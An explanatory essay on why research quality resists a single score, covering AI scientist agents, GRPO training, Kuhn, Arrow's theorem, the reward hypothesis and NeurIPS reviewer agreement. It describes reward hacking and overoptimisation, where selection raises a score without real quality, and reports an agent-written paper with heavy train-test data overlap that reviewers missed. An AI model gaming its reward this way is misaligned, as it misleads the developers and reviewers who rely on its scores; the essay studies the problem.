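# Why scientific research is hard to score with a single number, and the two usual ways of scoring AI scientist agents

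## AI scientist agents and the scores they are trained on

An AI scientist agent is a system, built around a large language model, that carries out several steps of research by itself. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code for an experiment, analyses the results and writes them up. Some definitions are broader. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) includes any language-model system that handles even a single stage of research, as long as the system, not a person, chooses the next action within that stage. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie et al., 2025), the usual design has a planner that breaks the problem into tasks, a memory, a set of actions such as searching the literature or running code, and a verifier that checks intermediate results.

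To train these agents, developers usually want to score their work with a single number, so that they can rank any two attempts. Research is hard to score this way because a study can be original but poorly controlled, or careful but dull, and experts who read the same paper may disagree about whether originality or rigor matters more.

### One run, from a theme to a paper

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave their agent, The AI Scientist-v2, the theme of a workshop on negative results and unexpected findings at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent produced about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the researchers changed its instructions to favour practical applications. The researchers picked three of the ideas to pursue.

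One of the three concerned compositional generalisation, a neural network's ability to handle new combinations of parts it already knows. The agent hypothesised that it could improve this ability by adding a training penalty that discouraged the network's internal representation from changing much between one step of the input and the next.

The agent then worked through four stages: building a minimal working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove one component to see what it contributed. Within each stage it built a tree of candidate experiments, each with its own script and results. A language model chose which branches to extend and which experiment to carry into the next stage. On made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes hurt it. The agent wrote this up as a negative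 result within the workshop's four-page limit.

Three reviewers, who knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones, gave the paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. These scores were high enough for acceptance, but the team withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do beforehand. Its other two submissions did not qualify for acceptance. Nobody edited the code or the text, but the team ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript. When the team inspected the successful paper's code, it found that roughly 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set, which could make the results unreliable. The reviewers did not mention the overlap in either of the two reviews that the team published.

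### Reporting, search and training

A score can be used just to report how good an agent is. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the project, describes an Automated Reviewer. This is a language model that writes five reviews of a paper under a conference's guidelines and merges them into a verdict. The team used it to compare versions of the agent and found that versions built on newer models produced papers with higher ratings.

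The language model that chose among branches of the experiment tree was guiding search, which means using a score to select and vary candidate solutions without changing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The underlying model is therefore no better at research after the run than it was before.

Training changes a model's weights, so whatever the score rewarded carries over to every later task. The AI Scientist ran on existing models without further training. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a model they call Faraday by scoring its attempts to reproduce figures from published papers.

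In practice, reporting a result is hard to separate from searching for a good one. If a team makes many attempts and publishes only the best, the published score tends to rise with the number of attempts even though the agent has not improved. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes this point about benchmark scores generally. The workshop experiment involved some of this selection, and the team was open about it. They wanted to see whether the agent could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it does so.

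### Why pressure makes a faulty score worse

A flaw in a score may hardly matter when the score is only reported, but it can ruin a search or a training run. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why with a small example. An agent can produce three outputs with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the outputs rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The outputs therefore score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so a search or training run that maximizes the score would favor the worst one.

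The bad output is also rare, so the fault in the score is easy to miss. Anyone who checks the score on typical work will see mostly the first two outputs, which it ranks correctly. Suppose the bad output turns up once in a thousand attempts. Someone who keeps the best-scoring of ten attempts will end up with it about 1% of the time, while someone who keeps the best of a thousand will end up with it about 63% of the time. Training that keeps making high-scoring outputs more likely will also come to favor the bad output, because it scores 0.64 and the next best scores 0.62.

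Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. Selection for high scores is enough to produce it, even if the model does not intend it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same effect in language models. They optimised against a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They used a separate "gold-standard" model in place of people, so that they could measure true quality without collecting more human judgements. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Over-optimisation is the stretch in which the training score still climbs while the better measure stalls or drops.

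True quality can fall a long way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes the fall exactly for a toy case with five possible outputs, where average true quality starts at 0.31. Best-of-n selection raises the average to about 0.68 and then, as n grows into the thousands, lowers it towards 0.10. Shifting the probabilities of the outputs directly, which is closer to what training does, raises it to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40 under strong optimization pressure. With a second faulty score in the same paper, both methods lower quality from the outset.

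Optimizing harder for a score does not always cause harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on what produces the very highest scores. More optimization keeps helping if those scores come mostly from exceptional work, but it eventually becomes useless or harmful if they come mostly from exceptional errors in the score. A developer who has only looked at average work does not know which case applies.

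### From a score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that adjust a model's weights to raise a number called the reward. The agent attempts a task and receives a reward, and the method then adjusts the weights so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely. One complete attempt, with all its steps and outputs, is called a rollout. For an AI scientist agent, a rollout might include reading a paper, writing code, waiting for experiments, fixing bugs and drawing a figure, with a reward only at the end.

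Many recent systems use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the average of the group serves as the yardstick. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per problem; Falck and colleagues, whose rollouts are far longer, used eight. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

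advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four rollouts with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the differences from it are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. Their squares average 0.02, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.141. Dividing gives the advantages:

| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.41 |
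| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.41 |

The update makes the steps in rollout D more likely and those in rollout A less likely, while B and C have no direct effect. In the standard version, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it was part of a good idea or a typing error. To prevent sudden large changes to the model, the method limits how much credit a single update can give for changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a fixed reference model.

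Because the formula divides by the spread of the group's rewards, only the relative differences between them matter. Rewards of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce exactly the same advantages as the rewards in the table. A gap of 0.01 therefore affects training as much as a gap of 0.2, and if the scorer's results vary randomly by 0.01, the agent learns from that noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that if all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, no matter how many of the attempts were wrong.

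GRPO uses only the reward, not the reasons behind it. Rollout B might be a sound experiment that was too small to settle anything, while rollout C might have tested its model on data from the training set and then described the result very well. GRPO treats them the same because both scored 0.4. If the workshop paper had been a rollout and its reviewers had supplied the reward, GRPO would have used their average score, 6.33, but not their complaints that the agent had tested only one type of network and had barely explained why the penalty should work.

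In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared training a model on only the final result of each attempt to "sucking supervision through a straw". In his example, a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training then reinforces everything in those three attempts, including any wrong turns the model took before it reached the answer.

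An agent can be trained on more feedback than a single score. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) let the model reread its own attempt alongside the error messages from its code, then train it towards the choices it would have made with that knowledge. This reached 48.8% accuracy on a set of competitive programming problems, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, so the text that a single score discards was clearly useful. Falck and colleagues take a smaller step by having the scorer also divide the credit among the turns of a rollout. But programming problems come with tests that settle which answers are right. Richer feedback helps an agent locate a mistake that the scorer has noticed, so it would not have helped with the overlapping data that the workshop reviewers overlooked.

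### Two ways to get the number

Falck and colleagues write that a well-defined reward for the broad goal of doing science is "hard, if not impossible, to define". Research is underspecified, meaning that nobody gives the researcher a complete statement of what would count as success. It also depends on context and admits many different kinds of solution, and people judge its quality subjectively. Compressing everything an agent did into a single number is still convenient for training because methods such as GRPO use scalar rewards, though nothing about science itself requires one.

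AI scientist agents are usually scored in one of two ways. The first is to derive a verifiable reward from a benchmark, which means that a fixed program computes the reward, such as a test score, a running time or the result of a proof check. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, is a well-known example, though it used the score to guide a search rather than to train a model. A language model proposes programs for a mathematical problem, and an evaluator runs each one and scores what it achieves, regardless of how the code looks. Ding and colleagues count FunSearch among the clearest successes in the field, because correctness does not depend on the model's own opinion. *Scientist World* (2026) extends the idea to training. It reproduces the method of a published paper until the method recovers the paper's result, defines what would count as progress beyond that result, and offers the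 outcomes of real experiments as rewards.

The second way is to have a language model, called an LLM judge, read or inspect the agent's work and score it. The judge often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for one task. Falck and colleagues used this method for Faraday. Their judge examines each attempt to reproduce a figure and scores it on five criteria, including whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes. It then averages the five scores into one reward.

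So far, the evidence of progress is firmer on tasks with well-defined metrics. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) observe that AI systems have advanced quickly on such tasks, but that their capacity for open-ended discovery remains unclear. Developers increasingly report both kinds of score for the same agent. In *ScientistTwo*, Pfister (2026) presents a system that takes a research problem and returns a paper with working code. Its solutions outperform the best human-designed models, and AI reviewers rate its papers higher on average than human-written ones.

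## Why the quality of research does not fit into one number

A benchmark program and an LLM judge both give a piece of research a single score. Before either can do that, someone has to decide what the research is worth, which depends on more than the research itself.

### The same result in different contexts

Copernicus's claim that the earth goes round the sun is now considered a model of great science. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), compared it with Ptolemy's older system, in which the earth stands still at the centre. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. A reviewer who scored it for accuracy in 1550 would have correctly found no improvement.

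The idea that the earth moves also clashed with the accepted physics, which used a stationary earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly. A claim that contradicts well-supported knowledge normally deserves a lower mark, but in this case the accepted physics was wrong.

Whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's depended on what the reader wanted it for. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took an astronomer about as much work with either system. Someone who only wanted to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards needed one circle per planet with Copernicus and two with Ptolemy.

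Fields also set different standards of proof. Particle physicists usually want a signal of five standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries, before they announce a discovery. Many psychology journals have long accepted results that chance would produce one time in twenty. A result strong enough to count as a finding in psychology can therefore be only a hint worth following up in particle physics.

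The AI Scientist-v2's negative result, for example, suited a workshop that had asked for such findings. An engineer looking for a better method would have got only a warning, and even that would have been worth little if another team had already published the same failure.

### Shared values, different weights

Kuhn thought that scientists largely agree on what makes a theory good. It should be accurate, so that its consequences match experiments and observations. It should be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It should be broad in scope, reaching well beyond the facts that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to facts that would otherwise look unrelated. And it should be fruitful, leading to new phenomena or new connections between known ones.

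Scientists who agree on this list of values can still choose different theories. They can apply the same value differently, as the two senses of simplicity show. The values also conflict, and even a single value, such as accuracy, can favor one theory on some facts and its rival on others. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of the rival phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which facts mattered more, and chemists disagreed about that without breaking any rule of their science.

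Critics accused Kuhn of turning the choice between theories into "mob psychology". He answered that they had misread him, and that the five values are good reasons that scientists do use. These values guide a choice without dictating it, so two scientists can weigh the same reasons, reach opposite conclusions and both be rational.

The philosopher Samir Okasha points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011) that when Kuhn denied that there is an algorithm for choosing theories, he meant that there are too many. Some are plainly bad, such as one that picks a theory that does worse than a rival on all five values. Many others remain, each with its own weights, and none is better justified than the rest. Okasha also suggests splitting vague values into clearer parts, so that "simplicity" becomes "few circles" and "little calculation", but this leaves more parts to weigh. Developers who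 write a rubric for an LLM judge face the same tradeoff, because a longer list of precise criteria makes each mark easier to give but leaves more weights to choose.

Kuhn's examples are contests between grand theories, but a small study leaves less room for argument. Falck and colleagues give this as a reason for training their agent to reproduce published figures. They expected agreement with human experts to be easier to establish on that task than in the peer review of whole papers.

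### What a weighted sum decides

The usual way to turn several marks into one is to multiply each by a weight and add them up. Take two projects, X and Y, marked out of ten:

| Project | Soundness | Novelty | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

X scores higher if soundness counts for more than five ninths of the total, and Y scores higher if it counts for less. Nothing in either project determines how much soundness should count. A plain average is also a choice of weights. Falck and colleagues average five marks, so a point for how closely a figure resembles the original counts as much as a point for scientific integrity.

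Weights mean little without the scales they apply to. If another scorer keeps the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 but marks novelty out of 20, X gets 6 for novelty and Y gets 16. X now totals 8.1 and Y totals 8.3, so the winner changes from X to Y even though opinions of both projects are the same. The scorer could first convert every mark to the same range, but that means deciding that, before weighting, the full range of novelty is worth as much as the full range of soundness.

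A weighted sum can also make it impossible for some projects to rank first. Suppose one project scores 9 for soundness and 1 for novelty, another scores 1 and 9, and a balanced one scores 4.5 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided projects totals 5 or more, so the balanced one, which totals 4.5, never ranks first. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, cite this as a well-known limit of adding up objectives. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would choose the balanced project and still give one number, so the problem here is the weighted sum.

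Developers face these choices when they train agents. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives agents that search for information a score between 0 and 1 for the final answer, plus a bonus for finding the right material along the way. The bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. The researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts and measured how often each weight reversed the order of two attempts at the same task, and how often it made training discourage an attempt it would otherwise encourage.

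Under GRPO, the size of a bonus's weight stops mattering when all the answers in a group otherwise score the same. Only the bonus then differs between them, so a weight of 0.01 moves the model as far as a weight of 0.25. If a research agent's attempts were all equally sound, a criterion that its developer considered minor would affect training as strongly as a major one.

### Rankings that run in a circle

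A scorer might hope to avoid weights by asking only which project is better on each criterion and then going with the majority. Here three criteria rank three projects:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | A | B | C |
| Novelty | B | C | A |
| Usefulness | C | A | B |

A beats B on soundness and usefulness, B beats C on soundness and novelty, and C beats A on novelty and usefulness. If winning on two of the three criteria makes one better overall, no set of single scores can match these results, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

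In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He wanted to know how a society could combine its members' rankings of several options into one overall ranking. Okasha noticed that the choice between scientific theories has the same form if each criterion counts as a voter who ranks the theories. Arrow asked for four things, which translate as follows:

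- **Unrestricted domain.** The method produces an overall ranking, without circles, however the separate criteria happen to rank the theories.
- **Weak Pareto.** If one theory beats another on every criterion, it also ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two, and not on where a third theory stands.
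- **Non-dictatorship.** No single criterion decides every comparison in which it has a preference.

Each sounds modest, but with three or more theories no method that works from rankings can satisfy all four.

Majority voting fails because it produces no ranking in the case above. Awarding points for places fails because the order of two projects can depend on how other projects perform. Suppose four projects compete, and each gets three points for coming first on a criterion, two for second, one for third and none for last. A comes first and B second on both soundness and novelty, while B comes first and A second on usefulness. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the other two projects then improve enough to overtake A but not B on usefulness, A falls to 6 points and B wins with 7, even though A and B compare as they did before on every criterion.

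Someone could accept a "dictator", meaning a single criterion that overrides all the others. A strict empiricist, for example, might let fit with the data settle every comparison and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha thinks this is unattractive even for empiricists, because real data contain noise. A theory that matches every data point has also matched the errors, so a theory that fits less closely can be the better one.

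Kuhn's problem was that there are too many reasonable methods for choosing between theories. If Arrow's conditions apply to theories, there is no reasonable method, and Okasha considers this the more serious threat to the rationality of science.

### Ways around Arrow's theorem

The theorem applies only when there are at least three options, so it doesn't cover a choice between two theories. This exception is little help in training with GRPO, which compares groups of more than two attempts.

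Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that rankings discard information. They do not show whether Y is slightly or vastly more novel than X, and they give no way to weigh Y's lead in novelty against X's lead in soundness. Knowing the size of the gap within each criterion is not enough. The method must also compare gaps across criteria, and once it does, Arrow's other conditions can all be met together.

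The Akaike criterion, a rule statisticians use to choose which curve to draw through noisy data, combines fit and simplicity into one number. It takes the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line with a log-likelihood of −100 and two parameters scores −102. A parabola with a log-likelihood of −99.5 and three parameters scores −102.5. The line wins because the parabola's fit is better by only 0.5, less than the 1 subtracted for its extra parameter. The criterion trades fit against simplicity at a fixed rate, and statisticians have arguments for that rate. Bayesians similarly multiply how plausible a theory was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence.

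A unit of fruitfulness is much harder to define. Okasha doubts that anyone can do more than rank theories by it. In his reply to critics, *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), he agrees with the philosopher Jacob Stegenga that Sen's escape does not work across all of science.

Multiplying marks instead of adding them avoids part of the difficulty. X then scores 27 and Y scores 40. If the scorer marks novelty out of 20, both products double and Y stays ahead. Multiplication compares percentage gains and losses, which make sense as long as each criterion has a true zero, even if the criteria share no unit. Okasha notes that such comparisons are enough to avoid Arrow's result, provided no mark is negative. But a developer could just as well raise each mark to a power before multiplying, and the powers would then act as weights. With powers of 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty,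 X wins again, by about 6.5 to 5.8. Okasha argues more generally that anyone who escapes Arrow's result this way tends to end up in Kuhn's position, with many acceptable methods and no obvious way to pick one.

In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) has a scientist grade each theory on each criterion, using one scale from Excellent down to Poor. Infinitely many methods of combining these grades satisfy his versions of Arrow's conditions, and he favours one that ranks theories by their median grade. In his illustration, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity, and grades Copernicus's theory Good, Bad and Very Good. Both medians are Good, and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins. The method assumes that a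 Good for simplicity is worth the same as a Good for accuracy, which is the comparison across criteria that Sen asked for.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, disputes a premise of this argument. Arrow's theorem assumes that a method must handle every conceivable set of rankings, but Morreau argues that most of them could never occur. New data can change which of two theories fits better, but not which is simpler. He builds a small model of science with seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity. The criteria could in principle rank the theories in more than two billion combinations, but at most 511 can arise in the model.

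Okasha conceded that he had overlooked this. He also pointed out that Arrow-style results hold for many restricted sets of rankings, so Morreau had not ruled out such a result for theory choice. The economist John Weymark has since settled a special case with two criteria and no ties. An acceptable method exists in that case, but among any three theories, at least one of the comparisons is decided by a single criterion.

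Morreau found that the impossibility returns, even in his miniature science, if the theories are varied enough and the method must apply the same formula to all of them. He does not think scientists have to use one formula, since fit and simplicity may deserve different weights in ecology and in physics. Developers of AI scientist agents have less freedom, because training on a large range of tasks is far easier with one formula for all of them. Falck and colleagues generate a new rubric for every task, but keep the same five headings and weight them equally. They avoid Arrow's theorem because their judge gives numerical marks instead of rankings, but they then have to specify how much a mark under one heading is worth under another.

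### Can a single reward express any goal?

Many researchers in reinforcement learning start from a more hopeful idea, the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward. It holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further and proposes that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. On that view, a research agent would not need to be taught Kuhn's values one by one, because it would pick up whatever abilities research demands by pursuing a suitable reward.

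Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations leave things out, as the balanced project shows, and that some priorities cannot be reduced to a number at all. Suppose soundness always comes first and novelty only breaks ties. If both can vary continuously, no single number reproduces that order. This last objection matters less in practice, because a developer who scores both qualities in whole points from 0 to 10 can multiply soundness by 11, add novelty and get exactly that order.

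Their point about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that has only received totals cannot tell what each quality contributed. If a laboratory trains an agent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and later wants more original work, the agent has to learn again from a new reward. An agent that learned from the separate marks could adapt much faster.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when the hypothesis holds. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full sequence of what an agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A single number can represent these preferences if and only if they meet four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, and research goals can break any of the four.

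Transitivity rules out circles like the one among projects A, B and C.

Independence means that if someone prefers one option to another, they still prefer it when each is mixed in equal measure with the same third option. A laboratory can easily violate this. Suppose it wants as many findings a year as possible while keeping the chance of a serious error in its annual report at or below 10%. Plan A yields 5 findings with a 10% chance of error, and plan B yields 8 with a 15% chance. The laboratory chooses A because B exceeds the limit. Plan C yields 2 findings and no errors. A coin toss between A and C gives 3.5 findings on average and a 5% chance of error, while a toss between B and C gives 5 findings and a 7.5% chance. Both are within the limit, so the laboratory now prefers the toss that includes B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the hypothesis does not cover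 some goals with limits.

Continuity means that the chance of a better result is always worth some small risk of a worse one. For example, some gamble between a brilliant honest result and a fabricated one must be exactly as good as getting a modest honest result for certain. A scientist who would accept no risk of fabrication, however small, for a chance at a brilliant result violates this condition.

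Completeness means having a view on every pair of options, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, think this is a demanding requirement. They quote the philosopher Ruth Chang, "A stick can't be greater than a billiard ball"; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A simple test distinguishes a tie from a missing comparison. If a judge rates a careful replication and a bold conjecture as exactly equal, a slight improvement to the replication should make it the better of the two. If the judge still cannot say which is better, the two were never equal, and any reward that scores both implies a comparison the judge did not make.

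Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition for rewards that depend only on the agent's latest step. Roughly, adding the same opening step to two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them but may not reverse it. When all five conditions hold, the value u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the rest of the history counts.

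Research routinely breaks the fifth condition. An agent that has kept its test data separate should report its test score, but one that has trained on the test data should collect fresh data first. Which next step is better depends on what the agent did earlier, so a reward computed from one step at a time cannot capture the preference, though a reward for the whole attempt can. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough if the reward for each step is the change it makes to the value of the entire record so far. They add that this reward may be impossible to compute, because it needs a complete memory of that record. A GRPO reward at the end of a rollout also depends on everything the agent did, so the judge has to find any early step that spoiled the experiment.

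Skalse and Abate (2022) consider similar goals in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* and prove that no single step-by-step reward can express certain tasks with several objectives or an aversion to risk. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a goal. Someone who thinks that a coherent goal must meet the five conditions can keep the hypothesis, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that whether it holds depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". But a laboratory with a firm limit on errors may reasonably think it has a goal even if that goal doesn't meet the conditions.

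### Whether anyone can write the number down

Even if one scientist's preferences meet every condition, so that a number representing them exists, people may still be unable to write it down. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building a reward from preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists for a task and construct it if so. Both take the preferences, or the task, as given. For research, that would mean having verdicts on complete records of projects, including kinds of project that nobody has yet attempted. Scientists tend to form these verdicts when they see the work, and they cannot always explain them. When Falck and colleagues asked human experts to rank their agent's attempts, they gave the experts simple instructions and told them to use their best judgement, in order to capture knowledge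 that people have but cannot state.

The score also depends on who is judging. Kuhn's scientists would each produce a different number, and combining their preferences is Arrow's original problem, with people as the voters. Boyer-Kassem's grades can be combined, but in more than one way. In his example, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. One theory wins if each scientist first reaches an overall grade and the group then combines those. The other wins, with the same individual grades, if the group first agrees on a grade for each criterion and then combines those.

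Research is also hard to score because its value can take decades to appear. Much of the value of Copernicus's system lay in what Kepler later did with it, so a preference over complete histories would have to include the sixty years between them. Falck and colleagues give their agent an hour for each figure and their judge ten minutes to examine it. A judge can assess the outcome of such a short task at once, but not the value of work that matters mainly as a step towards something else. This is also a common complaint about fixed objectives in general.

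### The case for a common standard

People who rank research for a living may think this problem is overstated. Funders rank proposals, editors accept or reject papers, and science has done well under both. Many comparisons also don't depend on the weights. A project that scores 4 for soundness and 2 for novelty loses to both X and Y under any weighting. If the AI Scientist-v2 had produced two versions of its workshop paper that differed only in whether the training and test data overlapped, no sensible scorer would have preferred the one with the overlap. An agent can make real progress by training on comparisons like these. The weights matter when one attempt is sounder and another is more original, and such pairs will probably become more common once an agent stops making obvious mistakes.

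David Hume offered a deeper defence in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. He thought that some judgements of taste are better than others, even though taste varies and beauty is not a property one can measure in an object. Good critics have strong sense and delicate perception, and they have practised, compared many works and cleared their minds of prejudice. Where such critics agree, their joint verdict is the standard. Hume used a story from *Don Quixote* to show that delicacy is real. Two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

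Kuhn came close to this position. In his earlier book he had asked, "What better criterion could there be than the decision of the scientific group?" He trusted the collective judgement of suitably trained people, even though no rule could replace it. This suggests that a developer could stop looking for the correct formula and instead assemble qualified judges and train the agent on what they jointly prefer.

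Expert judgement works best for flaws that are really in the paper, such as leaked test data, a missing control or a claim that goes beyond its evidence. A practised reader will notice these where others do not. Hume thought that no common standard could settle disagreements between equally good critics who differ in temperament or belong to different ages and countries. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume saw no point in asking which age has it right. A preference for bold work over careful work looks much more like this kind of difference than like noticing a flaw. On such questions a panel's average score depends on who was on the panel, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree.

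## How far expert judges of research agree

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. Each time, they picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two committees review each paper independently. Anyone who plans to train an agent on expert opinion first needs a measurement like this, because it shows how much shared opinion there is to learn.

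### Two committees for each paper

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger one in 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
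| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

Before the 2014 results came in, Lawrence had predicted disagreement on 20% of papers and Cortes on 25%, so the overall rate didn't surprise them much. The last row drew more attention, because it implies that a second run of the conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is based on only 87 acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence thought the share accepted again in a second run could be anywhere from 38% to 64%. The larger experiment later produced almost the same figure.

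These figures need a baseline. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If both had chosen at random, the first would have accepted a paper that the second rejected 0.227 × 0.773 of the time, or 17.5%, and the reverse would have happened equally often. They would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

of the papers. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less than chance. Some of those cases were near misses, in which the person responsible for the decision had noted that it could go the other way. If near misses count as agreement, the figure drops to 16.0%. On the other hand, the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, disagreement rises to 26.6%.

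Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used ICLR's public scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree on a paper, without sending any paper out twice. The estimates ranged from 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no reliable trend. They are probably slightly low, since the same method gave 21.9% under the conditions of NeurIPS 2021, where the measured figure was 26.6%.

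When one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other had an 85% chance of rejecting it too, but when one accepted a paper, the other had only a 49% chance of accepting it. Much of that gap is arithmetic, because committees that reject 77% of papers would agree on most rejections even if they chose at random. The gap is therefore weak evidence for the common conclusion that reviewers recognise bad papers better than good ones. The choice of highlights is better evidence. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

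*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments as a reason not to judge research agents by whether their papers pass peer review. The three reviewers of the AI Scientist-v2 workshop paper that passed peer review gave it similar scores, but three other reviewers might have scored it differently.

### Measuring agreement

A raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because it depends on how often the judges say yes. Suppose two reviewers agree on 82 of 100 papers. If each accepts half of the papers, they would agree on 50 by chance. If each accepts 90, they would agree on 82 by chance (81 acceptances and 1 rejection), so their agreement shows nothing. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

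kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first pair has a kappa of (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64, and the second has a kappa of 0. For NeurIPS 2021, kappa is about 0.34.

Some researchers think this correction is too harsh. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* compares it with an alternative version of kappa and argues that peer review is more reliable than its reputation suggests. But the harsh correction is the right one for training, because a judge who approves nearly everything will agree with other lenient judges while giving most attempts the same reward. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward.

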